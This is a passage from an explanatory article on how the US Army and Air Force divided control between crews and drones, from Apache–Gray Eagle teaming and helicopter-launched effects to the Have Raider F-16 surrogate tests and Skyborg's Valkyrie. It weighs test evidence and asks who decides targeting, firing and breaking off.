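The ground operator's role was clearer. Apache pilots usually held control only briefly, according to Vergun, and the operator kept all five levels throughout. The table shows how this arrangement divided the five decisions between them. Its entries on breaking off are partly inferred from the operator's continuing control.

| Decision | Usual practice in Afghanistan | What an Apache crew could take over |
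|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies | Ground operators | The route, at level 4, within airspace approved beforehand |
| Where its sensors look | Ground operators | The camera and laser, at level 3; the radar stayed with the ground station |
| What counts as a target | Ground commander or drone operators proposed it; Apache crew confirmed it before firing | Crew could also search for targets itself at level 3 |
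| Whether to fire | Apache crew for its own missiles, often after a ground commander's decision; ground operators for the drone's | The drone's missiles, by some accounts, but probably not in regular service |
| When to break off | Apache crew for its own attack; ground operators for the drone | Crew could redirect the drone at level 4, but operators could take it back |

### The 2019 operational test

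The next operational test of the AH-64E took place in August 2014 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where pairs of Apaches flew 22 missions against a mock enemy. DOT&E's *AH-64E* report for fiscal 2014 describes tests of Link 16, a network for sharing target positions among aircraft, and of video sent between Apaches and to the ground, but it gives no results for controlling a drone.

Meanwhile the Army was developing MUMT-X, an extended version of its teaming equipment, for the Version 6 AH-64E. Shephard Media's *MUM-TX ready for fielding on Apache Echo models* reported that MUMT-X would raise Apaches from level 2 to levels 3 and 4. The AH-64E had officially offered those levels since 2012, so the report suggests that crews were making little use of them. The War Zone's *This Is What The AH-64 Apache's New Extended Rotor Mast Does* reported that the older equipment had also generally connected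 to only one drone at a time.

DOT&E's *AH-64E* report for fiscal 2018 recorded problems with several Version 6 systems, including teaming, in early trials. The Army postponed the operational test to fix the problems, and DOT&E supported the delay.

The test took place between April and June 2019. Crews in Version 6 Apaches and the older Version 4 flew comparable missions against a mock enemy. The test also included live firing and simulated cyberattacks. The Version 6 crews succeeded more often, engaged targets from farther away, and found and attacked enemy radars at 4.5 times the rate of the Version 4 crews.

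DOT&E's *AH-64E* report for fiscal 2019 found that the improvements promised for MUMT-X "could not be demonstrated in an operational environment". When crews managed to connect to a drone, MUMT-X worked no better than MUMT-2, the older video link. DOT&E did not publish the number of attempts or failures, so it is impossible to tell whether the link nearly always failed or failed just often enough to prevent testers from measuring any improvement.

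The testers put much of the blame on the preparation that each connection required. Before a mission, several organizations had to exchange exact technical details so that the Apaches, drones and ground stations could work together. DOT&E also found that the cockpit controls, tactics, procedures and manuals were immature. These problems limited Version 4 crews as well, so the new equipment was not the only cause. They would have been especially hard to overcome in the improvised pairings that Davis described, where a crew might not know which drone it would meet.

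DOT&E recommended that the Army improve the connection with drones, simplify the cockpit controls and write better training material. The report includes no reply from the Army, but the Army kept working on the connection. In October 2020 it flew an Apache with a Shadow and an extended-range Gray Eagle, after modifying the software in their radios, according to AIAA's *US Army Performed Crewed, Uncrewed Teaming Tests with AH-64 Apache, Two UAVs* (2021).

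The U.S. Army was still checking whether its aircraft could work together in January 2026. Its *Center meets interoperability milestone across Army aviation platforms* describes a two-week test, the first on that scale, with two versions of the Apache, a Black Hawk, a Gray Eagle and a drone ground station. The testers reported one minor and one major technical problem.

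## The Army's shift to small drones launched from helicopters, 2020–2026

The Army developed its Apache and Gray Eagle teams during wars in which the enemy could seldom shoot down a drone, so a Gray Eagle could circle over an Afghan valley for hours. But Russia and China protect their forces with layers of radars and long-range missiles, and would probably soon shoot down a large drone circling within range. By 2020 the Army wanted its aircraft to find or create gaps in such defences, according to the magazine Army Aviation.

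The Army turned to launched effects, small drones that a helicopter, a vehicle or a team on the ground releases towards the enemy. The "effect" is whatever the drone does when it arrives, such as finding targets, jamming radars, relaying radio messages, acting as a decoy or striking something. The Army began testing them on a Black Hawk at Yuma in September 2020. It also tested them with the Gray Eagle, a larger drone that it then planned to use to carry them, The War Zone reported.

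### Cuts to scouts, Shadows and Gray Eagles

Russian helicopter losses in Ukraine strengthened the case against sending crews forward. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the loss of several Ka-52 attack helicopters to the time they spent exposed, and estimates that modern defences often respond within a minute. Many air defence missiles also outrange the Apache's Hellfire missiles. Large drones were vulnerable too. In spring 2025, Houthi forces in Yemen, whose defences were much weaker than Russia's, shot down seven American Reapers in about six weeks.

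In February 2024 the Army cancelled the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, the helicopter it had planned as the Kiowa's true successor, and announced that it would retire the Shadow. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, said the fighting in Ukraine had shown that aerial reconnaissance had fundamentally changed.

On 30 April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to field drones and launched effects in every division (Department of Defense, 2025) by the end of 2026 (Army Times, *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army*). In early May, George and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll announced further cuts in the U.S. Army's *Letter to the Force*, saying they would stop buying "outdated" AH-64D Apaches and "obsolete" Gray Eagles. The Army also cancelled the competition to replace the Shadow (Breaking Defense, 2025). Major General Clair Gill, who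 headed the Army's aviation school, said the cuts were "maybe deeper than we thought", although his officers had spent nine months planning changes of their own.

The announcement about the AH-64D was odd because, as Overt Defense (2025) pointed out, the Army was mostly rebuilding those helicopters as AH-64Es. In practice, the Army would get rid of the AH-64Ds it still flew, which George called "very expensive to maintain". It did not say at first whether newer Apaches would replace them. In November 2025 it announced that the 10th Combat Aviation Brigade was exchanging its AH-64Ds for Version 6 AH-64Es, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Army AH-64E V6 Apaches Validated in Massive Counter-Drone Drill* (2025). The plan also cut one air cavalry squadron from each active combat aviation brigade. Such squadrons had taken over the Kiowa's scouting role, using Apaches and Shadows.

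What the Army decided about the Gray Eagles it already owned is less clear. Breaking Defense described the decision in one article as a ban on further purchases and in another as divestment, which would mean disposing of the existing fleet. George and Driscoll's letter mentioned only purchases. A General Atomics spokesman objected that soldiers who had used Gray Eagles in combat wanted more of them, according to The War Zone's *Stop Buying MQ-1C Gray Eagle Drones Army's Top Leadership Decrees*. The Army was still testing a Gray Eagle with its helicopters in January 2026, so it had not abandoned the older kind of teaming. But aviation leaders wanted to send drones forward for much of the armed reconnaissance that crews used to do, according to Defense News' *Army aviation charts new course as it grapples with surprise cuts* (2025).

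### Launching a drone from an Apache

The Army has done most of its recent testing with the Altius-700, made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can fly for about four hours and up to 460 kilometres, according to NextGenDefense, and can carry a munition comparable to a Hellfire. The Army calls an armed version the Long-Range Precision Munition (LRPM), and Janes gives its range as about 290 kilometres.

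Army engineers designed a common launcher, the Launched Effects Dispenser for Ground and Rotorcraft (LEDGR), so that each new drone would not need its own. It works with a larger Modular Effects Launcher that can carry a mix of drones, sensors and munitions. The government owns the design rights and can share them with several manufacturers. Engineers fired drones from a test stand in Alabama in 2025, then put the launcher on an Apache (Skelley, 2026, *New capability gives Apache ability to control complex unmanned systems*).

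The crew can fly forward behind hills or trees, launch the drone, and return without showing itself to the enemy. A rocket propels the drone out of the launcher. This helps because a drone dropped from a low, slow helicopter would have little height in which to reach flying speed.

The Army intends crews to control drones in flight with Uncrewed Vehicle Control, a standard set of software meant to work with many kinds of launched effects (Ballew, 2026, *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper*). In April 2024, 17 soldiers tried proposed cockpit and cabin controls in a simulator developed for the Army's utility helicopters, and engineers changed some of the software on the spot in response to their comments. *Soldiers test launched effects prototypes* (Skelley, 2024), which describes the test, does not report how busy the controls kept the soldiers.

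With cabin controls, a soldier in the back of a Black Hawk could manage the drones while the pilots flew. An Apache has no cabin, so the job would probably fall to the gunner. In the Army's 2007 simulator study, gunners missed radio calls while handling just one drone.

Boeing plans to connect launched effects to the Apache through Version 6.5, a software upgrade intended for the whole fleet. The upgrade has an open systems interface, a standard connection that lets the Army add equipment without rewriting the helicopter's core software. Boeing has connected launched effects from two companies to Apache hardware in its laboratory, according to *AH-64 Apache* (Boeing, 2025). It is also designing larger touch screens to reduce the crew's workload. Ten Apache pilots tested a prototype display in 2025, but it was for detecting and countering enemy drones, not for commanding friendly ones, according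 to *Early Soldier feedback plays a vital role in user interface prototype testing* (Knighten, 2025).

### The flight tests of 2026

The first drone launch from an Apache took place at Yuma on 26 February 2026, less than six months after the Army set the requirement. Daniels (2026), who managed Apache modernization, gives that date in *Apache Helicopter Integrates Launched Effects in Rapid Six-Month Development Effort*. The helicopter launched the Altius-700 once from a hover and once in forward flight, according to DroneXL (2026). Aviators from the Army's development centre flew the test, according to Defence Leaders' *Apache Attack Helicopter Fires Altius-700 Drone in Landmark U.S. Army Integration Test*.

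The launch showed that an Apache could release the drone safely. Daniels and Skelley do not say who controlled the drone afterwards, despite the headline of Skelley's article. The launch seems to have bypassed the Version 6.5 interface, since Boeing was still planning a first live firing through that interface when it published *AH-64 Apache* (2026) in April.

The evidence on controlling several drones comes from launchers other than helicopters. In May, during an exercise in Morocco, one soldier controlled two LRPMs in a simultaneous strike and, two days later, three. These were only the munition's fifth to ninth test launches, and program staff carried them out from the ground with compressed air. *PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy and One-to-Many Control* (Ames, 2026) quotes the soldier praising the simple set-up but gives no workload figures.

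A Black Hawk crew launched and controlled several drones during three days of tests in Virginia in June, according to the U.S. Army's *Army conducts successful Launched Effects-Medium Range flight test on Black Hawk* (2026). In July the Army took the system to Project Convergence, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, where two drones with infrared sensors found, identified and located a target, and an LRPM struck it.

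| Test in 2026 | Launched from | Drones | What the crew or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuma, February | Apache | Altius-700, launched twice | Crew launched it; later control not reported |
| Morocco, May | Ground | Two LRPMs, then three | One soldier controlled each group in flight |
| Virginia, June | Black Hawk | Several, number not reported | Aircrews launched and controlled them |
| Fort Irwin, July | Black Hawk | Two sensing drones and one LRPM | Crew employed the drones; targeting data also went to a corps headquarters |

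None of these accounts gives the distance the drones flew, so they do not show that a crew has controlled one at the ranges of 290 and 460 kilometres that the aircraft can reach. After the June test, the Army said it could keep command "at extended ranges" but gave no figure. It also did not report failed launches or lost links, which were the most useful details in the Pentagon's earlier reports on the Apache.

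### Giving a task to a group

A crew can draw a route and point a camera for one Gray Eagle, but can hardly do this for three or more small drones at once, so software has to do more of the flying and searching. The Army wants launched effects to share information and coordinate as a "wolfpack". For example, some drones might find a radar while another attacks it.

The table compares the two arrangements. The right-hand column is partly inferred because the Army has published little about what a crew enters in the cockpit.

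| Decision | One Gray Eagle at level 4 | A group of launched effects |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies | Crew draws the route | Crew or headquarters sets the task; software works out much of the route |
| Where its sensors look | Crew points the camera | Software searches and reports what it finds |
| What counts as a target | Crew identifies it on video | Drones propose a target; a headquarters or the crew confirms it, or the munition identifies it |
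| Whether to fire | Crew fires after seeing the target | A person commits the munition, perhaps before anyone has seen the target |
| When to break off | Crew or ground operator redirects the drone | A supervisor can stop the attack if the link allows it; otherwise the drone follows its programmed instructions |

The biggest change may be the order of decisions. An Apache crew normally identifies a target and then fires a Hellfire at it. With an armed munition that can fly for hours, the crew can launch first and leave identification for later. A supervisor could still withhold the attack after launch.

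In a separate demonstration at Project Convergence, a crewed aircraft launched an LRPM that, in Ballew's words, "independently identified and terminated" a threat. Cenciotti (2026), in *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch*, writes that a Black Hawk crew used an Altius-700 to find a target autonomously, share its data and strike. Neither says whether a person had chosen the specific target before launch.

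That detail determines how to classify the weapon. Under Pentagon policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets itself once activated. Ames describes the LRPM as semi-autonomous and "optionally human-on-the-loop". The semi-autonomous label fits if the munition recognized a target that someone had already picked, but not if it searched an area and selected a target itself.

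Some decisions also move up the chain of command. At Fort Irwin, the sensing drones sent target coordinates to a corps headquarters, which commands several divisions, to help it decide on further attacks. Janes reports that the Army sees the LRPM as a division-level weapon. A helicopter crew might therefore carry the munition to its launch point while a headquarters far to the rear chooses the target. The crew would then have a smaller role than Apache crews had in Afghanistan.

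Distance makes it hard for the crew to keep supervising. A helicopter at 30 metres and a drone at 300 metres lose direct radio contact beyond about 93 kilometres over flat ground, according to the radio horizon formula, and sooner if the helicopter hides behind a hill. An LRPM at its full range of 290 kilometres would need a relay, such as a satellite or another drone. It would also take about two and a half hours to get there at the average speed of an Altius-700 that covers 460 kilometres in four hours, or about 115 kilometres an hour. By then the crew that launched it might have landed, so another operator would have to take over or the munition would have to finish the attack by itself.

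Carrying the drone on the helicopter may at least ease the preparation that caused much of the trouble in 2019. A crew that brings its own drones knows in advance which ones it will use, and technicians can check the connection before take-off. The crew still has to make the connection work after launch, when an enemy may be jamming it.

### Where the programs stand in late 2026

The Army's dates for putting these drones into service do not match. In April 2026, Skelley wrote that the Army was aiming for a first helicopter capability by late 2026. By July, Ballew expected launched effects to reach units as early as fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027). Ames wrote that the Army would begin fielding the LRPM by the end of 2027, ahead of schedule.

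Most divisions will therefore probably not have helicopter-launched drones by Hegseth's deadline, although they might meet the order with ground-launched drones. Verification of Version 6.5 was also late. Boeing reported in *Transforming the AH-64 Apache for the future* (2025) that it was flight-testing the version in Arizona in May 2025. By October it had finished the last test of the baseline software, but it still had documentation and verification to complete in April 2026.

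There is no public sign that the Army has retested, under realistic combat conditions, the faults found in 2019. In trials in October 2020 and January 2026, it checked whether the aircraft could work together but did not measure how well crews fought with the improved link. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for air-launched effects but none for the AH-64E or the Gray Eagle. A Gray Eagle test in September 2025 concerned new GPS equipment, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finalizing Report On Gray Eagle As Lead Aviation Platform For MGUE*. Even so, when the Army announced the 10th Combat Aviation Brigade's new Apaches in November 2025, it called teaming with drones their "most revolutionary feature".

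## Have Raider: an F-16 stands in for a drone, 2015–2017

The Army began with drones that ground crews already flew, then gave helicopter crews partial control of them. The Air Force wanted an uncrewed jet that could keep up with a fighter without a ground crew flying it. To develop software for such a jet, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin used a modified F-16 as a surrogate, or stand-in. They flew it in two test series called Have Raider, in 2015 and 2017.

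The tests supported Loyal Wingman, a program the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) launched in mid-2015, according to Vice's *Robotic fighter jets fly into mock combat*. A loyal wingman is an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with a crewed fighter and carry out tasks for it. AFRL's *Autonomy for Loyal Wingman Testbed* (2016), a notice asking industry for possible test aircraft, placed the drone under the "tactical command" of the crewed lead. It ruled out tethering the drone to a ground station or having the lead direct it full-time. The software therefore had to handle all basic flying by itself, a requirement Fortune's *Autonomous fighter jets join the F-35* (2016) quoted from the notice.

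Loyal Wingman fitted the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, which sought a military advantage through artificial intelligence and closer teamwork between people and machines. In March 2016, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, who championed the strategy, proposed pairing an unmanned F-16 with an F-35. He had no plans for machines that could kill without human input, but he warned that a rival might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", according to *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016).

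Kris Kearns, who led AFRL's autonomy work, described a more modest division of labour in C4ISRNET's *Loyal Wingman program seeks to realize benefits of advancements in autonomy* (2016). She said the lead pilot would "command" the drone, and avoided the word "control" because she did not want a pilot to have to fly two aircraft. For its demonstrations, AFRL treated the drone as a weapons truck that would carry extra weapons for stealth fighters, which have room for only a few. The laboratory was developing only the software, and left the Air Force to decide whether to convert old F-16s or buy a new aircraft, and what missions to give it.

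### The F-16 had a pilot aboard

The surrogate was VISTA (Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to fly like other aircraft. It first flew in 1992 and moved to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, in 2000. The research company Calspan operated it.

*VISTA* (Thurling and Landers, 2001), a briefing for researchers who might use the aircraft, says that the pilot in command sits in the rear seat with all the primary controls. The "customer" sits in front to try out the experimental system and has little responsibility for the aircraft. Experimental computers send commands to the F-16's own flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces. The pilot in command can disconnect the experimental computers at any time, and automatic monitors can also disconnect them. The aircraft then flies like an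 ordinary F-16.

Kearns told C4ISRNET that a pilot was in the cockpit during the earlier formation flights, and VISTA's design requires one. Vice was therefore wrong to call the Have Raider aircraft "pilotless", although software was flying it.

A safety pilot makes testing much quicker. Thurling and Landers point out that testers do not need a self-destruct system, can try out failures more aggressively, and do not have to abandon a flight over a planning mistake. The testers could change the experimental software and have the aircraft ready to fly in less than an hour. AFRL later upgraded VISTA and renamed it the X-62. In the laboratory's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development*, experiment leader Matthew Niemiec estimated that having a safety pilot let his team test ten times as much. The X-62 has since flown mock air combat under the control of software that developed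 its tactics through machine learning.

But a safety pilot can also hide a weakness, because stepping in early keeps anyone from seeing how a failure would have ended. Lockheed gave no figure for how often the Have Raider pilots took over, in either its announcement or its later case study.

### Flying behind a real fighter

In Have Raider I, VISTA flew with a Block 50 F-16, an ordinary fighter with its own pilot, as the lead. VISTA flew in various formations behind the lead, left to make a practice attack on a ground target, and returned to the formation. Lockheed dates the flights to 2015, but in October 2016 Kearns said that what seem to be the same flights had taken place about two years earlier.

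Formation flying is harder than following a route because the correct position keeps moving. Lockheed has not published its method, but any software that flies formation has to repeat roughly the same steps many times a second. It adds the required spacing to the lead's position to find the wingman's slot, measures how far the wingman is from that slot, and adjusts power, bank and pitch to close the gap.

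Turns complicate this because a wingman on the outside has to fly farther than the lead in the same time. Suppose the lead is turning at 200 metres per second on a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres, and the wingman is 1.5 kilometres to its outside. To stay abreast of the lead, the wingman has to fly a circle with a radius of 6.5 kilometres at 260 metres per second. The software must either fly the wingman that much faster or let the formation change shape and restore it afterwards, as human wingmen often do.

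A wingman rejoining the lead could collide with it, so Lockheed linked the formation software to its automatic collision avoidance system. FlightGlobal's *USAF looks for autonomy breakthrough* describes a similar AFRL system, then in flight tests at Edwards. In that system, aircraft share their positions and speeds over a data link. The software predicts where each one will be, identifies the most likely collision among up to 19 aircraft, and picks one of nine escape manoeuvres.

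If a wingman is 1,000 metres behind the lead and closing at 30 metres per second, a simple prediction shows a collision in 33 seconds, even though the wingman intends to slow down. A system that reacted to every such prediction would never let the two aircraft join up. AFRL's solution was to have the system go on standby within a set range of distances and closing speeds. In early 2017 the laboratory was still working with pilots to determine that range, so Have Raider I had apparently not settled it.

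The Air Force's existing system for avoiding the ground rolls an F-16 level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, then relies on the pilot to take over. Kearns told FlightGlobal that software for an uncrewed jet would also have to keep flying the aircraft after the recovery without heading back into the ground.

### Switches, stored missions and wing signals

The testers tried three ways for the lead pilot to give orders. Warwick describes them in *Lockheed's Skunk Works Demos Autonomy For Unmanned Loyal Wingman*, based on an interview with Shawn Whitcomb, Lockheed's manager for the program.

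With direct control, the pilot used the F-16's upfront controls, a panel of buttons just below the head-up display. The panel is better suited to entering numbers than to steering, so the pilot probably entered values such as a heading or height, although Whitcomb did not specify. This gives the lead the most control over where the drone goes, but it is close to the arrangement Kearns wanted to avoid, since the pilot has to work out the drone's movements while flying another aircraft.

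The pilot could instead select a preplanned mission. VISTA then flew it, assessed the damage to the target and rejoined the formation. This took very little of the pilot's attention, but people had planned the mission before take-off. If the target had since moved, the pilot would have had to find another suitable stored mission or return to direct control.

The third method used the movements of the lead aircraft. Pilots keeping radio silence may roll to 90 degrees and back, a "wing flash", to tell a wingman to change position. Lockheed programmed VISTA to respond to this, for instance by moving from a position alongside the lead to one closer in and further back. The signal's meaning depended on the phase of the mission, which is probably essential because fighters also roll steeply to turn or to dodge a missile.

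It is unclear how VISTA detected the roll. If it used a camera or another sensor of its own, the method would work in radio silence. If it received the lead's bank angle over a data link, the roll saved the pilot some button presses, but an enemy listening for radio signals could still detect the lead's transmissions.

*UAV as a Reliable Wingman* describes earlier flights in which a T-33 jet under computer control held formation with a crewed F-15, probably in the same series as the 2004 trial in California. When the researchers cut the fast data link, the T-33 moved away to a safer distance and then returned. Have Raider I added a practice attack, several ways to give orders, and a wingman with a fighter's performance.

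### Planning the attack on board

Students at the Test Pilot School ran the Have Raider II flights as their final project over two weeks at Edwards in March 2017. "We wanted to put mission planning on the unmanned asset itself," Whitcomb told Warwick, so that the drone would not need a ground station for it.

Engineers installed an extra processor in VISTA to run the mission autonomy, software that turns a task into routes, sensor use and tactics. The software from Have Raider I remained as the flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely and follows routes and manoeuvre commands. A communications gateway carried instructions from the new processor to VISTA's flight control computer. The mission autonomy could therefore choose a route without working out how to move the control surfaces.

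This time the lead aircraft was simulated on the ground and connected to VISTA by a data link. An operator set the priorities for a ground attack. The software worked out which tasks mattered most and what aircraft and weapons were available, then planned the mission with VISTA as one of the participants.

The testers then disrupted the plan. In the main case, they made a simulated surface-to-air missile site appear without warning, and the software chose a new route that reduced VISTA's exposure to the missiles but still reached the target. Lockheed has not published the algorithm. A common method gives each possible route a penalty for time within range of enemy missiles, fuel used and delay, then searches for the route with the lowest total penalty that still completes the task.

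Suppose the missiles have a range of 20 kilometres and the planned route passes 5 kilometres from the launcher. The aircraft would spend about 39 kilometres within range, or 155 seconds at 250 metres per second. A route that passes 18 kilometres from the launcher cuts this to about 70 seconds. A wider detour avoids the missiles altogether but uses more fuel and may arrive too late. The weights in the calculation determine how much danger to accept to reach the target. The software picks the route, but whoever sets those weights before the flight makes part of the decision to press on or break off.

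Air & Space Magazine's *Military Drones Can Now Deal With Threats on Their Own* explains that VISTA received a message that the lead had detected the threat, although Whitcomb told Warwick that the vehicle "saw" it. The test therefore covered how the software responded to a threat report, not whether the drone could find a hidden launcher with its own sensors. The report arrived over a data link, which an enemy defending a missile site would have good reason to jam.

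The testers also removed one type of weapon to see how the software would rearrange the mission, and added targets and several missile sites. In another case they cut the data link at a critical moment. VISTA was supposed to continue the mission as planned and rejoin the network when the link returned.

With this kind of lost-link behaviour, the lead cannot call off the attack while the link is down. Whitcomb did not say whether a real drone in that position should be allowed to release a weapon. Designers of today's uncrewed wingmen still have to decide this before each flight.

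Renee Pasman, another Lockheed manager, told Air & Space Magazine that VISTA reacted as her team had hoped. Some of the student pilots, all of them experienced aviators, then flew the same missions without knowing what surprises were coming or how the software had dealt with them. This was the best part of the test's design because it could show how good the software's choices were compared with a person's. The results were still under evaluation when the magazine published its article.

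Whitcomb said that a computer could follow the rules for a mission perfectly and so "follow the mission intent to the letter". However, a pilot may depart from the rules because following them would defeat the mission's purpose, for example when a supposed missile site turns out to be a decoy meant to push aircraft into a trap. AFRL's chief technology officer, Morley Stone, told FlightGlobal that the "litmus test" of an autonomous system was how it handled an event nobody had planned for. The software in Have Raider II did not know when or where a threat would appear, but its programmers had presumably prepared it for missile sites, missing weapons and broken links.

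### Open standards for software and orders

Have Raider II also tested Open Mission Systems (OMS), a standard owned by the Air Force that specifies how software and equipment from different companies exchange data. Military aircraft have traditionally used proprietary connections, so the Air Force often had to go back to the original manufacturer to add a sensor or a program. Under OMS, companies can keep the inner workings of their products secret as long as they document the connections.

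The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell* gives the example of adding a target-recognition program to an aircraft. If the radar and cameras already follow the standard, the program can receive their images and report what it finds without any changes to the sensors. Engineers still have to adjust the displays and fault-monitoring software and make sure that the whole system works. AFRL therefore promises "plug and talk" rather than "plug and play", meaning that a new component can exchange data with the rest of the aircraft.

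A companion standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), is a set of messages that one machine can use to give another a mission-level command, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*. It grew out of STANAG 4586, the NATO standard that defines the levels of interoperability. In Have Raider II, orders from the simulated lead reached VISTA as UCI messages.

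In 2017 the message format was further along than the cockpit controls that would turn a fairly simple instruction from the pilot into such a message. Lockheed was still developing those controls and began to evaluate them during the test. Pasman told Warwick that the company was comparing several designs, from touchscreens to voice recognition, for how well they conveyed the pilot's intent and how much effort they took.

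The standards were also unfinished. Tokar's 2016 review, *A Comparison of Avionics Open System Architectures*, found that OMS did not adequately define how to organize data. Tokar also thought both standards were hard for outsiders to obtain, and she could not tell how far UCI had moved from a set of messages towards a full open system with rules for checking compliance. The Air Force has since addressed at least the access problem by releasing version 2.5 of UCI in January 2026 and putting the complete documents online as the *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026).

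Kearns hoped that AFRL could put the autonomy software in a box that would plug into any aircraft. She thought a box that had learned to deliver weapons from one aircraft should be able to learn to do so from another. But she was doubtful about moving it from an F-16 to a much slower drone such as the Reaper, because the time available to react to a surprise would be so different. A common message format does not solve that problem. Have Raider II showed that an added processor could direct VISTA through a standard interface, but the team did not move the processor to a second type of aircraft.

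### What the two tests proved

Lockheed Martin (2017) announced that Have Raider II had met its three objectives: planning and flying the attack, reacting to changing threats and failures, and running on fully OMS-compliant software. Lockheed Martin's *Unmanned Military Case Study* goes further and calls the abilities proven. Neither source gives the number of flights, how often the software failed, or how closely VISTA followed its planned routes. The magazine articles add little independent evidence because most of their detail also comes from Whitcomb and Pasman. Captain Andrew Petry, an AFRL engineer, endorsed the results, but in Lockheed's own press release.

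The basic claims are still credible, since Have Raider I resembled flights that other researchers had already managed, and the replanning in Have Raider II took place in a simplified setting where the software received the position of each threat. But VISTA followed stored missions or direct orders when it flew with a real lead in 2015, and the lead was on the ground when it did its own planning in 2017. The tests therefore did not show that a crewed fighter could fly safely beside a jet that was changing its own plan, or that the fighter's pilot would understand what the jet was doing and why.

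Even less evidence supports the claim in Lockheed's announcement that effective teaming reduces a pilot's mental workload. The Army published workload ratings after its 2007 simulator study, but Lockheed published none, and Have Raider II had no lead pilot in the air whose workload could be rated. AFRL was only starting to measure how F-35 pilots coped with different combinations of tasks, to find out which tasks a drone could usefully take over.

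None of the reports mentions the release of a real weapon, and Vice noted that it was unclear who would authorize the drone to bomb or shoot. Kearns told FlightGlobal that AFRL intended for a pilot always to take part in identifying targets and in any use of deadly force. Software could help the pilot recognize a target. Have Raider did not test that arrangement, because the targets were part of the scenario and nobody had to judge from a sensor image whether they were real.

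The table sets out who made the five decisions. Several entries are inferences, particularly those on targets and breaking off.

| Decision | Have Raider I | Have Raider II |
|---|---|---|
| Where the drone flies | Lead pilot, through direct control, wing signals or choice of a stored mission; software held the formation and followed the route | Software, following the operator's priorities |
| Where its sensors look | Unknown | Unknown; testers supplied the positions of threats |
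| What counts as a target | Mission planners, before take-off | Operator and testers; software decided the order of tasks |
| Whether to fire | Lead pilot started the practice attack | Software planned the simulated attack after an operator had assigned it |
| When to break off | Lead pilot, or the stored mission when it ended; safety pilot could take over | Software could reroute; safety pilot could take over |

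AFRL planned to move on to drones about 2.4 metres in size by fiscal 2019, and to demonstrate a full strike mission with crewed and uncrewed aircraft in fiscal 2022. Kearns expected the technology to be ready for service five to ten years after that. Major General Robert McMurry, who commanded the laboratory, said in September 2016 that its work on autonomy was "not fully funded". AFRL set up the Skyborg program in October 2018 and hoped to have a prototype in early operational use by 2023, according to its *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative*.

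## Skyborg and the low-cost wingman, 2018–2023

Have Raider's software flew one expensive F-16 with a pilot aboard. A practical loyal wingman needed software that could fly several kinds of aircraft, and an aircraft cheap enough to lose. AFRL had been working on low-cost aircraft since 2016, and in Skyborg it tried to combine them with such software. Skyborg was a software architecture that the Air Force wanted to put on many aircraft, rather than a particular drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

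### An aircraft cheap enough to lose

The Air Force calls an aircraft "attritable" if it can fly many missions but costs little enough that commanders could accept losing it in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Skyborg Makes First Flight Aboard Kratos Mako*. Such an aircraft falls between a cruise missile, which flies once, and a fighter, which has to last for decades.

Suppose one sortie in twenty ends in the loss of the aircraft. With an $80 million fighter, roughly the price of an F-35, the average loss is $4 million a sortie, and sometimes a pilot as well. With a $2 million drone, it is $100,000. If the Air Force adds $3 million worth of sensors and radios to the drone, the average rises to $250,000. That is still far less than for the fighter, but the drone now costs two and a half times as much to replace. The equipment may therefore matter more than the airframe in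 a commander's decision whether to risk the drone.

AFRL concentrated on the airframe. It wanted to stop the steady rise in the cost of combat aircraft by using better design tools and commercial manufacturing methods, according to AFRL's *XQ-58A Valkyrie demonstrator completes inaugural flight*. In July 2016 it gave Kratos, a company known for its target drones, a contract for the low-cost strike drone that became the XQ-58A Valkyrie, according to AIN's *First Flight for the Low-Cost 'Loyal Wingman'* (2019).

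The contract was worth $40.8 million, and AFRL and Kratos shared the cost. Inside Defense reports that the Air Force wanted a drone that could reach Mach 0.9 and carry 500 pounds (about 227 kilograms) to a target 1,500 nautical miles (about 2,800 kilometres) away and return. The price target was $3 million or less for each of the first 99 aircraft, and $2 million or less each in orders of 100 or more.

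The Valkyrie takes off with the help of a rocket and lands by parachute, according to Host (2019). It can therefore operate without a runway, which an enemy would probably attack early in a war. But a ground crew has to collect the aircraft and prepare it again after every flight.

The XQ-58A Valkyrie first flew on 5 March 2019 at Yuma Proving Ground, for 76 minutes, a little over two and a half years after the contract. On the last of AFRL's five planned test flights, on 9 December 2020, it flew in formation with F-22 and F-35 fighters, according to AFRL. The same month, Kratos received a $37.8 million Skyborg order to integrate, test and deliver Valkyries (Macey, 2020, *Kratos to Supply XQ-58A Valkyrie Unmanned Aircraft to USAF under Skyborg Program*). That sum includes engineering work, so it does not show what one aircraft cost.

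### What the autonomy core decided

The software was called the Autonomy Core System. AFRL chose the contractor Leidos to design it by adapting software from Sea Hunter, an uncrewed Navy ship, according to Trimble's *AFRL Taps Leidos To Adapt Sea Hunter Autonomy For Skyborg*. Reusing the ship's software fitted the aim of portability, although a jet, unlike a ship, can't stop while its software computes its next action.

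The core received basic commands from a ground station. It then chose a flight path and throttle settings to carry them out, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Autonomous aircraft 'brain' completes first flights*. The Air Force planned for the core to take commands from a fighter as well. The fighter's pilot could tell a drone to find and track targets in an area, and the core would fly the drone there and send back the positions of any enemy it found.

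A geo-fence and a flight envelope limited the 2021 flights. A geo-fence is a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, and a flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it can fly safely. The software has to account for both together because how early the aircraft must turn away from a fence depends on how tightly it can turn. The radius of a level turn is r = v² / (g × tan φ), where v is the speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle.

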